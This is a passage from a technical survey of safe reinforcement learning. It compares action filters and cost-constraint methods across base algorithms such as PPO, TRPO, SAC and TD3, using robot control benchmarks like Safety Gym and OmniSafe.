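They tested both versions with A2C and TD3 on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and an energy management task, with seven training runs each. As predicted, the two versions performed the same with A2C. With TD3, the environment version did clearly better on the three harder tasks, partly because several runs of the policy version failed to converge. Adding loss terms for the distance between proposed and executed actions fixed this. The best improved policy version then at least matched TD3 with a penalty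 in the environment, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

### A benchmark across base algorithms

Krasowski and colleagues ran the broadest test of filters on different base algorithms. They used PPO with continuous and with discrete actions, TD3, SAC and DQN, with ten seeds for each combination. Training lasted 60,000 steps for balancing an inverted pendulum and 200,000 steps for holding a quadrotor at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. All the filters used the same precomputed safe set.

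No filtered run violated the safety rules, whatever the base algorithm. On the quadrotor without a filter, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC ended with violation rates of 94% to 96% and average rewards between −0.86 and −0.90. Discrete PPO learned to fly safely without a filter and reached an average reward of −0.11.

The next table gives the quadrotor results after training, with random safe actions as replacements. Each entry shows the average reward (closer to zero is better) and the share of steps in which the filter changed the action.

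| Base algorithm | Filter | Proposed | Proposed with penalty | Executed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | replacement | −0.39 / 23% | −0.28 / 10% | −0.43 / 86% | −0.36 / 41% |
| PPO, continuous | projection | −0.31 / 47% | −0.33 / 44% | −0.44 / 68% | −0.39 / 57% |
| PPO, discrete | replacement | −0.13 / 2% | −0.11 / 0% | −0.42 / 82% | −0.38 / 32% |
| PPO, discrete | projection | −0.34 / 46% | −0.24 / 2% | −0.44 / 74% | −0.35 / 16% |
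| TD3 | replacement | −0.19 / 12% | −0.21 / 13% | −0.18 / 7% | −0.21 / 6% |
| TD3 | projection | −0.25 / 26% | −0.22 / 26% | −0.21 / 28% | −0.21 / 28% |
| SAC | replacement | −0.15 / 5% | −0.15 / 5% | −0.15 / 5% | −0.16 / 5% |
| SAC | projection | −0.20 / 52% | −0.19 / 49% | −0.19 / 49% | −0.20 / 49% |
| DQN | replacement | −0.05 / 0% | −0.06 / 0% | −0.07 / 1% | −0.07 / 0% |
| DQN | projection | −0.09 / 12% | −0.05 / 0% | −0.06 / 0% | −0.05 / 0% |

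Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one hurt PPO in every case. With discrete actions and replacement, it raised the intervention rate from 2% to 82%. The off-policy algorithms changed little or improved slightly. Krasowski and colleagues average over all five learners and conclude that recording the executed action helps with projection and hurts with replacement. Separating on-policy from off-policy algorithms seems more informative. With projection, recording the executed action improved the average reward of the three off-policy algorithms from −0.18 to −0.15 but lowered that of the two PPO versions from about −0.33 to −0.44.

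The pendulum was easier, and almost every filtered combination finished between −0.06 and −0.15. The two clear exceptions again combined PPO with projection and the executed action, and they finished at −1.14 with continuous actions and −0.52 with discrete ones.

The penalty, a simple constant, gave the best results on average and helped most with PPO. When a fail-safe controller supplied the replacement action, instead of a random choice among safe actions, the penalty cut discrete PPO's intervention rate from 41% to 1% and SAC's from 17% to 4%. Masking had mixed results on the quadrotor. It gave TD3 its best reward, −0.16, but left continuous PPO at −0.43 and DQN at −0.15.

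Replacement did better than projection on average. Judging by the intervention rates, this may be because projection leaves the system at the edge of the safe set. Few actions there remain safe at the next step, so the next proposed action is likely to need correcting too.

The table is less useful for ranking the base algorithms. All had 200,000 training steps, which favours methods that reuse data, and each had its own tuned settings. The two versions of PPO also differ from each other as much as PPO differs from SAC. In both tasks, the safe set surrounds the point the system should reach, so a filter that steers the system away from danger also steers it towards the reward.

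### One barrier filter on TRPO and DDPG

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) applies the same control barrier filter to TRPO and to DDPG, the off-policy predecessor of TD3, so the two base algorithms can be compared with the filter held fixed.

The filter starts from a rough model of the system and learns the model's errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty. It then finds the smallest correction to the action that satisfies the barrier condition even if the prediction is off by a set number of standard deviations. If no correction suffices, the filter comes as close as it can to meeting the condition, and the guarantee applies to a somewhat larger set of states.

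The filter alone would keep the robot safe, but the algorithm would keep updating a policy that the robot does not follow. Cheng and colleagues therefore add the corrections from earlier iterations to the policy's output. If the policy proposed 0.8 and the filter executed 0.5, the next policy includes that −0.3 correction. Only the newest correction then comes from outside the policy. Storing every earlier policy and filter would be impractical, so they train a second neural network to predict the sum of the earlier corrections.

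The theorem's safety guarantee holds for any learner, with a probability set by the width of the uncertainty margin. A margin of two standard deviations gives about 95% confidence in one prediction, but a guarantee for a whole episode would need a wider margin because hundreds of predictions all have to be right. The theorem's performance guarantee limits how much return one update can lose, and it holds only for TRPO because it uses the limit on KL divergence. It also requires the exact sum of earlier corrections, so the version with the second network may lose the performance guarantee.

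In one test, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the filter's initial model overestimated both its mass and length by 40%. Both filtered algorithms stayed within the limit throughout training and quickly came close to the best reward. Plain TRPO and DDPG broke the limit badly while learning.

The second task was to drive the fourth of five cars in a line, saving fuel while keeping at least 2 metres from the others. Almost all runs without a filter had collisions, even late in training. With the filter, neither TRPO nor DDPG ever broke the distance limit. TRPO also learned faster and reached a higher reward with the filter than without it, but DDPG failed to find a good policy either way.

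### Filters learned from data

Oh and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated car with more than 40 observation variables, too many for an exact reachability computation. They first trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe, along with a neural network that predicts whether a state is safe. One filter relies on this network's prediction. The other simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car reaches a state known to be safe, such as a complete stop.

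SAC trained through each filter with five seeds on two tasks. One had pillars to avoid, and the other rewarded driving fast around a circle inside a walled square. The simulating filter allowed no violations. The network alone allowed some, but fewer than plain SAC or CPO. Final returns matched or exceeded those of plain SAC. On the circle task, the simulating filter made learning much faster, probably because it removed attempts that would have ended at the wall.

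The comparison with CPO measures data needs more than safety. Each method trained for 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on the other. With batches of 30,000 steps, as in the hazard robot's training, CPO would get three to five updates. The experiments applied the filter only to SAC, so only the proof supports the claim that the base algorithm doesn't matter.

*FAITH* (2026) updates the task policy on-policy, through the filter, and trains the filter and its safety critic off-policy from stored data. The filter can therefore keep learning from earlier accidents and near misses after the policy has stopped having them. However, the filter changes while the policy learns, which violates a premise of Oh's theorem.

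### Policies that rely on their filter

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) points out that a policy trained behind a filter may never learn to be safe on its own. In the example where the filter executes "left", PPO gets no signal to stop proposing "straight" if it learns from the proposed action and there is no penalty. Without the filter, or if the filter's model were wrong, the robot would drive into the hazard on 90% of its visits to that state.

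Oh and colleagues reply that the filter should stay in place during deployment. The policy and filter together are then safe and, if the filter is perfect, perform as well as any safe policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keeps the filter in both training and deployment, and argues that the policy learns to choose strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. This approach works if the filter is reliable and fast enough to run on the robot. Yang and colleagues doubt that it would be fast enough on humanoid robots, which have little spare computing power and noisy estimates of their own state.

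Some policies need their filter less as training progresses. In Cheng's pendulum task, the filter had stopped intervening by the last iteration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports a similar decline in interventions for a drifting car. In the benchmark, however, projection was still correcting about half of SAC's actions at the end of training, with or without a penalty.

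Yang and colleagues try to make the filter unnecessary after training. During training, they filter PPO's actions and add a reward for proposals that already satisfy the barrier condition. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot trained this way walked around obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. Their theorem shows that a filter designed for continuous time still works in a simulator with small time steps, up to an error that vanishes as the steps shrink. The theorem covers only the filtered training runs, so safety at deployment again depends on what the base algorithm, PPO, has learned.

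Penalizing overrides can also hurt performance by pushing the policy away from the edge of the safe set when the best safe action lies there. In Markgraf and colleagues' navigation task, where the shortest route passed close to obstacles, adding a penalty slightly lowered A2C's return.

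## Off-policy base algorithms

SAC and TD3 worked well behind an action filter, which doesn't need an estimate of the policy's total cost. A limit on total cost requires this estimate, which PPO and TRPO can get by averaging the cost over a fresh batch. SAC, TD3 and DDPG usually rely instead on a critic trained on stored data. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this critic tends to underestimate cost, so the safety mechanism permits too much of it.

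### Estimating cost from stored data

All three algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer, often a million of them. For a stored step with cost c and next state s′, training moves the cost critic's estimate Q_c(s,a) towards

c + γQ_c(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the current policy would choose in s′. This lets old data inform an estimate for a new policy. The policy then shifts its actions to increase Q_r − λQ_c, where Q_r is the reward critic. λ rises when the average of Q_c over a batch of stored states exceeds the limit.

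The stored states can distort this average even if the critic is accurate. If the robot has recently stopped driving near hazards, the buffer still holds many states close to them, which raise the estimated cost. If it has just discovered a shortcut through a hazard, the buffer holds few states from that route, and the estimate is too low.

The critic's predictions are also on a different scale from the cost limit, because they estimate discounted future cost from a single state rather than total cost over an episode. To convert the limit, Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, multiply it by (1 − γ^T)/(T(1 − γ)), where T is the episode length. This assumes that cost is equally likely at every step. For the hazard robot, with T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 becomes 2.5, so an error of 0.5 in the critic corresponds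 to 5 hazard steps per episode.

### How a noisy critic hides violations

Suppose the robot's true cost is 30 per episode, or 3.0 in the critic's units, whichever of five steering commands it chooses. The critic's estimate for each command has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. If the policy picks the command with the lowest estimate, that estimate averages 2.42, because the lowest of five such errors averages −0.58. The multiplier update then uses a cost of about 24 per episode, so it lowers λ when it should raise it.

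Bootstrapping makes the underestimation worse because it trains the critic on its own estimates for later states, so each underestimate becomes part of the target for the preceding state. If every step added a bias of −0.005, the total would approach −0.005/(1 − γ) = −0.5 for γ = 0.99.

The same process makes the reward critic too optimistic, because the policy favours actions with overestimated rewards. SAC and TD3 counter this by training two reward critics, and SAC uses the lower estimate when it updates the policy. The usual Lagrangian version of SAC, SAC-Lag, has only one cost critic. Wu and colleagues point out that errors in the cost estimate also do more harm, because the multiplier update compares that estimate with a fixed limit, whereas a reward critic can be far off and still rank the actions correctly.

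The multiplier can't correct this bias, because it stops changing once the estimated cost equals the limit. If the estimate is 0.5 too low, the true cost settles around 30 instead of 25. PID control makes λ react faster, but that doesn't help if λ is reacting to the same wrong estimate. The bias partly limits itself, because the policy puts less weight on low cost estimates as λ falls, and at λ = 0 it no longer selects for them.

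Wu and colleagues measured the bias by running SAC-Lag's current policy for 100 test episodes and comparing the actual discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both tasks they examined, the critic severely underestimated cost and the policy exceeded the cost limit. Training the older off-policy methods more on the same data, by increasing the number of updates per environment step, improved reward but not constraint satisfaction.

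### Making the cost estimate pessimistic

*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) replaces the expected cost in SAC-Lag with the average cost of the worst outcomes, known as the conditional value at risk. This average guides both the policy and the safety weight λ. If costs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of the worst 10% is about μ + 1.75σ. In the steering example, an estimated mean of 2.42 and a standard deviation of 1 would give about 4.2, so λ would rise.

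This σ measures how much cost varies between episodes, not the critic's error. WCSAC therefore remains cautious even with a perfect critic, and it can still allow violations if the critic underestimates both the mean and the spread. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) adds a version that learns the quantiles of the cost, because the normal approximation may underestimate the cost.

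Wu and colleagues base their pessimism on the critic's uncertainty instead. Their method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains four to six cost critics from different starting weights and uses

mean of the estimates + k · their standard deviation,

usually with k = 0.5. If five critics estimate 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.7, the result is 2.51. This is just enough to raise λ, but still well below the true 3.0. All the critics learn from the same data, so they can share an error that their disagreement doesn't reveal. On one button-pressing task, CAL's estimate was not above the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the rarity of costs there.

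CAL also changes the weight on cost from λ to

max(0, λ + w · (estimated cost − limit)),

with w = 10 on most tasks. This works like the proportional term in PID control, and the proof that it damps oscillations extends the result by Platt and Barr that Stooke and colleagues used. Both parts of CAL turned out to be necessary. Without the pessimism, it never reached a safe policy on two of the button tasks, and without the extra term it oscillated severely.

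On each task, CAL reached returns comparable to the best on-policy method's, with far fewer samples than the 5 million the on-policy methods used. None of the on-policy methods met the limit on every task. Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where a policy bid for 47,244 advertisers and could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL's constraint violation rate was 17.3%, compared with 19.5% for CUP and 22.7% for WCSAC, and CAL brought in more than twice the payments of either.

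A more direct remedy is to measure cost in new episodes. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* builds on SAC but periodically runs the current policy and updates λ from the observed costs. This removes the critic's bias from the multiplier, although the policy's actions still depend on a critic. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) corrects the critic instead. It adds an artificial cost near stored unsafe states and raises that cost when the critic's estimates fall below the costs measured along current trajectories. The original method was on-policy, which suggests that fresh data alone doesn't prevent a critic from underestimating cost.

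### CVPO and its comparison across base algorithms

Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO), by Liu and colleagues, replaces the gradual multiplier and the usual policy update with two steps. The first step, which the derivation treats as probabilistic inference, finds an ideal distribution q over actions. This distribution has the same form as in FOCOPS, with the critics Q_r and Q_c in place of the advantages, but CVPO computes new penalty weights on cost and KL divergence at each update by solving a small convex problem on replayed states. The resulting q keeps the estimated cost within its limit and stays within a set KL divergence of the old policy. The second step uses supervised learning to train the policy network to give high probability to actions that are likely under q, subject to another KL limit.

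CVPO doesn't correct the cost critic's errors, so an accurate solution can still be unsafe. Suppose driving straight has a true cost of 3.5 in the critic's units and turning left has 1.5. To meet a limit of 2.5, the robot may drive straight at most half the time. If the critic underestimates both costs by 0.5, q may drive straight 75% of the time if the KL limit allows it. The true cost is then 3.0, or 30 per episode.

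The method's bound on cost is similar to CPO's but has an extra term because the fitting step doesn't check cost. With γ = 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01, the bound multiplies the largest expected cost advantage by about 1,500, compared with 1,400 for CPO. The bound also assumes that the current policy is safe. If an update exceeds the cost limit, the next bound starts from the higher cost, so in theory violations can accumulate. A second result makes this less likely. If the first step has a larger KL limit than the second, the next update can still reach a safe distribution after one bad fit from a safe policy. Both results assume accurate critics.

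Liu and colleagues compared CVPO with SAC, DDPG and TD3, each with the same PID-controlled multiplier, and with CPO, TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag. They used ten seeds on five tasks, in which a robot had to run in a circle, reach goals or press buttons. All methods had networks of the same size, and the off-policy methods also shared the discount factor and the rule for training the cost critic. The results appear as curves and ratios:

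| Methods | Samples needed | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, DDPG and TD3 with PID | far fewer than on-policy methods | lower than CVPO for comparable safety | less reliable after convergence than on-policy methods |
| TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag | far more than CVPO | low and variable for PPO-Lag | closer to the limit than CPO |
| CPO | far more than CVPO | below CVPO at equal total violations | above the limit on Goal and Button tasks |
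| CVPO | up to 1,000 times fewer than on-policy methods | comparable to TRPO without a cost limit | upper quartile below the limit after convergence |

CVPO reached the same reward as the on-policy methods with 100 to 1,000 times fewer total violations. The comparison between the Lagrangian methods is more relevant to the choice of base algorithm. Over the last 20% of training, the on-policy versions met the limit more reliably than the off-policy ones, even though the off-policy ones used PID control. This fits the critic-bias explanation, but the experiment didn't isolate critic bias, because the multiplier rules may also have differed.

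Liu and colleagues also made the tasks easier to learn by lengthening the simulation's time step, shortening the episodes and, in the Goal tasks, keeping the layout fixed. Their ratios may therefore not apply to the standard versions.

### SGPC and results from 2026

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses the oscillation that begins when the multiplier λ falls after a policy becomes safe. Its method, Safety-Guiding Policy Constraint, adds a second multiplier that never falls.

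At each policy update, SGPC takes the policy's action in a replayed state and samples 15 or 63 small changes to it. It then chooses the change Δa, possibly zero, that minimises

0.1 · |Δa| + max(0, Q_c(s, a + Δa) − ĝ − d),

where |Δa| is the total size of the change across all parts of the action. Moving a steering command from 0.3 to 0.2, for example, is worthwhile if it lowers the predicted excess by more than 0.01. The policy's loss then pulls it towards the altered action with weight μ. This weight grows whenever SGPC finds a useful change and otherwise stays the same, so the full pull returns as soon as the policy becomes unsafe again. SGPC isn't an action filter, because the robot still executes the policy's own actions.

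The correction ĝ is the critic's average estimate minus the average discounted cost of recent episodes. In the steering example it would be 2.42 − 3.0 = −0.58, which cancels the bias. ĝ is the same for every state. Liu, Zhang and Cong call it a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and remaining episode lengths.

The first multiplier, λ, doesn't use this correction. Its update also evaluates the altered action, which usually has a lower predicted cost than the one the robot takes. λ may therefore be even lower than in SAC-Lag, and much of the safety may come from μ. Choosing among up to 64 candidates can also favour those whose cost the critic underestimates.

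The experiments compare SAC and TD3 under each of the same three mechanisms, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. Training lasted one million steps on the first four tasks and three million on the others. Each entry gives the return and cost over 500 test episodes.

| Task | SAC-Lag | TD3-Lag | SAC-PID | TD3-PID | CVPO | SAC-SGPC | TD3-SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,331 / 22 | 2,540 / 20 | 1,618 / 28 | 1,506 / 14 | 1,659 / 11 | 2,886 / 7 | 2,201 / 5 |
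| HalfCheetah | 3,322 / 195 | 2,186 / 10 | 2,521 / 3 | 2,163 / 20 | 1,988 / 19 | 2,658 / 0 | 1,998 / 16 |
| Hopper | 932 / 17 | 1,096 / 73 | 1,128 / 34 | 1,058 / 32 | 1,244 / 11 | 1,121 / 4 | 827 / 1 |
| Walker2d | 921 / 27 | 2,680 / 14 | 1,608 / 17 | 1,792 / 15 | 2,144 / 15 | 2,831 / 2 | 2,851 / 12 |
| Humanoid | 5,974 / 1 | 6,085 / 29 | 5,697 / 9 | 5,926 / 24 | 3,006 / 2 | 6,006 / 0 | 5,926 / 1 |
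| Point Goal | 20.6 / 21 | 23.5 / 24 | 26.2 / 27 | 23.9 / 23 | 26.8 / 25 | 25.6 / 13 | 23.3 / 10 |
| Car Goal | 34.8 / 26 | 29.9 / 27 | 34.8 / 23 | 30.7 / 25 | 34.3 / 24 | 31.8 / 13 | 29.5 / 14 |
| Point Button | 32.6 / 27 | 34.7 / 17 | 33.2 / 22 | 35.2 / 21 | 32.4 / 25 | 29.4 / 14 | 33.8 / 9 |

With a plain multiplier, the choice between SAC and TD3 makes a large difference, but neither is consistently safer. SAC-Lag has a much higher cost than TD3-Lag on HalfCheetah and a much lower one on Hopper. SAC-Lag's cost of 195 has a standard deviation of 389, consistent with one run near 1,000 and four near zero. Its return has a similarly large spread. The limit probably had almost no effect on one of the five policies, which the average alone may not show.

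Both SGPC versions stayed within the limit on all eight tasks, partly because they used only about half of the permitted cost on Point Goal and Car Goal, where several less cautious methods earned more reward. Their stability on Point Goal also depends on the number of candidates. SAC-SGPC returned 25.6 with 64 candidates, but only 19.5 to 20.0 with 16, 256 or 1,024, where the standard deviation was about 10. Four runs near 25 and one near zero would give about this mean and standard deviation.

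The results also narrow CVPO's earlier lead. On Point Goal and Car Goal, its return and cost are close to those of SAC-PID, and on Humanoid its return is about half of SAC-PID's. But CVPO's cost stays close to or below the limit on every task. When Liu, Zhang and Cong lowered the limit to 5 on Hopper, CVPO's cost was 2.0, while SAC-PID's was 58 and TD3-Lag's was 390.

On-policy methods did much worse on the navigation tasks with the same number of steps. On Point Goal, CPO and CUP had returns of 7.1 and 9.9, although both stayed within the limit on average. Their returns were still rising on several tasks, so these figures reflect learning speed rather than final performance.

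### Fewer unsafe steps or a better estimate

PPO and TRPO gather data with the same policy whose cost the safety mechanism limits. Off-policy algorithms can explore with a different policy, so training can be unsafe even if the final policy is safe. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) therefore limits exploration too. Its method, COX-Q, shifts actions towards higher estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. If that cost is already too high, COX-Q searches for a direction that improves reward without raising cost.

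This kept costs during training well under control on running tasks with speed limits. On navigation tasks it made little difference, because raising reward rarely conflicted with lowering cost and the critic underestimated cost early in training. Li and colleagues conclude that this bias, rather than exploration, is the main bottleneck when costs are rare. They also found that CAL became too cautious on such tasks with 20 updates per step, the usual setting in its original experiments, so they used one update per step.

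Their driving experiment counts unsafe events directly. Each method trained one policy per scenario for 512,000 steps, with a cost limit close to zero. The entries give the number of collisions and off-road events during training, then collisions in 2,000 test episodes.

| Scenario | PPO with PID | SAC-Lag | CAL | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 3,697 / 331 | 1,570 / 194 | 1,544 / 186 | 1,665 / 99 |
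| Intersection | 4,969 / 183 | 1,755 / 33 | 739 / 23 | 1,123 / 12 |
| T-junction | 5,513 / 195 | 1,965 / 55 | 1,675 / 36 | 1,794 / 21 |

PPO had 2.4 to 2.8 times as many unsafe events during training as SAC-Lag, and more collisions afterwards. The exact ratios aren't reliable because the comparison used only one seed and different multiplier rules for PPO and SAC. But SAC-Lag's advantage is large and appears in all three scenarios, even though its cost estimate is less reliable. Both algorithms trained for the same number of steps, so if PPO trained longer to catch up, it would have even more unsafe events.

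More efficient learning doesn't always compensate for a biased estimate. Suppose PPO needs ten million steps to train the hazard robot and spends the permitted 2.5% of them, or 250,000, in hazards. If SAC needs one million steps and spends 10% of them in hazards, that is only 100,000, a saving of 150,000. But if its critic leaves the final policy with a cost of 30 per episode instead of 25, the extra hazard steps cancel that saving after 30,000 episodes of deployment. If training takes place in a simulator, where hazards harm nobody, SAC doesn't have this advantage. A few hundred test episodes would usually reveal the excess cost, and the designer could then retrain with a lower limit.

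## Benchmark comparisons with the safety mechanism held fixed

In most of the experiments so far, researchers introducing a new method also chose the tasks, baselines and tuning. Public benchmarks are better for comparing base algorithms because they test many methods under the same rules. Several also apply the same safety mechanism to both PPO and TRPO.

### Safety Gym and its successors

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym from 18 combinations of three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robots are Point, which is the hazard robot from the first section, Car, which has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo, which walks on four legs with three controls each. The Goal task is the hazard robot's task from that section. In Button, the robot has to press the lit button among several while avoiding moving obstacles, and it is penalised for pressing the wrong one. In Push,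 it moves a box to a goal. Level 2 has more dangers than level 1. Training lasted ten million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo, always with a cost limit of 25.

Returns from different tasks have different scales, so Ray and colleagues divide each return by that of plain PPO on the same task. They measure violations as

max(0, J_C − 25) / (J_C of plain PPO − 25).

If the cost limit is 25, plain PPO has a cost of 75 and the constrained policy has a cost of 30, they exceed the limit by 50 and 5, so the normalized violation is 5/50 = 0.1. The constrained policy's cost rate is also divided by plain PPO's.

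*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on newer simulation software because the old interface was no longer supported. It added two robots, tasks in which the robot runs in a circle between walls, and running tasks with a speed limit. The SafePO library was released with it. OmniSafe, a second library from much the same research group, reports its own results on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Both libraries keep the cost limit of 25.

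Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GUARD*, added robot arms, a drone and tasks such as chasing moving targets. All eight of their algorithms use TRPO, with identical networks and training procedures. Liu and colleagues had built IPO's barrier on PPO, but *GUARD* moves it to TRPO. Using one base algorithm makes the comparison of safety mechanisms fair, but it can't show whether they would rank the same on PPO. Zhao and colleagues also write that every algorithm inherits TRPO's performance guarantee, which seems too strong. TRPO's bound applies to whatever objective it maximises. In methods that use a Lagrange multiplier, that objective is reward minus weighted cost, so the bound doesn't limit the loss of reward alone.

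### The averages from 2019

Ray and colleagues averaged their results over all 18 tasks and three seeds per task:

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag use the same safety mechanism, a Lagrange multiplier, with different base algorithms. Switching from PPO to TRPO changed the violation by 0.008. Keeping TRPO but replacing the multiplier with CPO's calculation changed it by 0.575, about 70 times as much. CPO earned a much higher return, but mostly by breaking the limit. On the Doggo tasks, its violation was 1.065, slightly worse than that of unconstrained PPO.

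This surprised Ray and colleagues, because CPO had beaten a learned multiplier in 2017. They attribute it to approximation errors. The two mechanisms probably respond to such errors differently. A learned multiplier adds up past violations and so eventually compensates for a persistent error, whereas CPO starts afresh at every update and has no such running total to correct estimates that are always too optimistic. Ray and colleagues also left out the cost shaping that had helped CPO in its original experiments.

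The factor of 70 also partly reflects their code. Ji and colleagues ran CPO from different libraries on four navigation tasks. Its cost averaged 2.8 times the limit with OpenAI's original code and 1.5 times with SafePO.

The OmniSafe results show the same pattern, but less strongly. Averaged over eight navigation tasks, the final cost was 28.7 for TRPO-Lag, 32.6 for PPO-Lag and 40.1 for CPO. CPO exceeded the limit on all eight tasks. On TRPO, switching from the Lagrange multiplier to CPO's mechanism changed the cost by 11.4, about three times the 3.9 change from switching between TRPO and PPO under the multiplier.

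### How much of its lead TRPO-Lag inherits

TRPO-Lag's return in the 2019 averages is 38% higher than PPO-Lag's. Some of this lead may have nothing to do with safety, because plain TRPO also earned more than plain PPO. A rough check is to divide each constrained return by the return of the same base algorithm without a constraint. The results of Ray and colleagues allow this for each robot:

| Robot | PPO-Lag | TRPO-Lag | Plain TRPO | PPO-Lag ÷ PPO | TRPO-Lag ÷ TRPO |
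|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 | 0.565 | 1.436 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.374 | 1.158 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.054 | 0.688 | 0 | 0.08 |

About four fifths of TRPO-Lag's overall lead over PPO-Lag comes from the Point tasks. TRPO-Lag earned 62% more reward than PPO-Lag there, but plain TRPO also earned 44% more than plain PPO. Dividing the first ratio by the second leaves a lead of only 13%. On Car, the two constrained methods earned the same reward, but plain TRPO earned more than plain PPO, so the constraint reduced TRPO's reward slightly more. On Doggo, neither constrained method learned to do the task usefully.

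The check assumes that a constraint reduces the return by a fixed proportion, which is only an approximation, and the averages come from three seeds per task. Still, they give little reason to think that a multiplier works better on TRPO than on PPO. TRPO seems to have been the stronger algorithm on the Point tasks even before the multiplier was added.

### Five matched pairs on fourteen tasks

OmniSafe has the widest set of matched pairs. It tests PPO and TRPO with each of five mechanisms: a plain multiplier, a PID-controlled multiplier, Sauté, Simmer and early termination. Unlike *SteinGate*, it tabulates results for Sauté and Simmer on PPO. The benchmark covers six running tasks with speed limits and eight navigation tasks (both levels of Goal and Button, for the Point and Car robots). Training lasted ten million steps.

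The next table counts how often each version of a pair had the higher return.

| Mechanism | Running: PPO | Running: TRPO | Navigation: PPO | Navigation: TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| PID multiplier | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Sauté | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Simmer | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Early termination | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 10 | 30 |

The PPO versions have a slight lead on the running tasks, winning 18 of 30 comparisons. This could easily be chance, since two equally good algorithms would give PPO at least 18 wins about 18% of the time. On navigation, TRPO won 30 of 40, and it would win at least that many by chance only about 0.1% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence for TRPO because the 40 comparisons aren't independent. If TRPO learns to drive to a goal more easily, it will tend to win all five comparisons on the same task.

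Nearly all of TRPO's advantage comes from the Goal tasks, where its versions won 19 of 20 comparisons. On the Button tasks they won 11 of 20. Most methods had returns close to zero on the Button tasks, and many had negative returns, so the winner of a comparison there often performed poorly too.

The TRPO version had a higher return with each of the five safety mechanisms on the level 1 Goal tasks for both robots. Each entry gives the return and the cost.

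| Mechanism | Car Goal, PPO | Car Goal, TRPO | Point Goal, PPO | Point Goal, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 / 58.1 | 36.6 / 55.6 | 25.4 / 55.7 | 27.2 / 45.9 |
| Multiplier | 13.3 / 21.7 | 27.0 / 26.8 | 13.0 / 25.8 | 18.5 / 23.0 |
| PID multiplier | 10.6 / 30.7 | 25.5 / 28.9 | 8.4 / 25.7 | 19.2 / 21.4 |
| Sauté | 7.1 / 21.7 | 16.7 / 23.6 | 7.1 / 20.0 | 16.2 / 29.9 |
| Simmer | 8.5 / 19.0 | 15.1 / 23.2 | 8.3 / 25.3 | 11.6 / 30.0 |
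| Early termination | 17.9 / 21.6 | 22.1 / 18.0 | 16.0 / 19.2 | 16.3 / 22.1 |

In four of these ten comparisons, the TRPO version had both the higher return and the lower cost. In the other six it had a higher cost, so some of its extra return may have come from taking more risk. To estimate how much, we can assume that PPO's return rises linearly with cost between its constrained and unconstrained results. With the multiplier on Car Goal, PPO would gain about 0.55 of return per unit of cost, so TRPO-Lag's extra cost of 5.1 would account for only 2.8 of the 13.8 gap in return. The same calculation accounts for 5.1 of the 9.1 gap with Sauté on Point Goal, and for 2.6 of the 3.3 gap with Simmer. TRPO's advantage is therefore fairly clear with either multiplier and doubtful with Simmer.

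Dividing the constrained returns by the unconstrained ones gives a different result here than it did for Safety Gym. On Car Goal, plain TRPO earned only 10% more than plain PPO, but TRPO-Lag earned twice as much as PPO-Lag. TRPO kept 74% of its unconstrained return under the multiplier, while PPO kept 40%. Under PID control, the figures were 70% and 32%. The difference between the plain algorithms therefore doesn't explain the size of the constrained gap, though it might explain the direction, since plain TRPO had the higher return on seven of the eight navigation tasks and plain PPO on four of the six running tasks.

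Early termination gave the smallest relative gap between PPO and TRPO on Point Goal. On Car Goal, it gave the second smallest absolute gap in return, after no mechanism at all. Early termination doesn't weight cost by a changing multiplier or add a large penalty, so the base algorithm trains on something close to its usual problem. PPO may therefore lose more than TRPO when the scale of the learning signal changes, a possibility raised in the earlier sections on multipliers and modified rewards. The benchmark didn't test this explanation, and the settings of OmniSafe's PPO could equally well be responsible.

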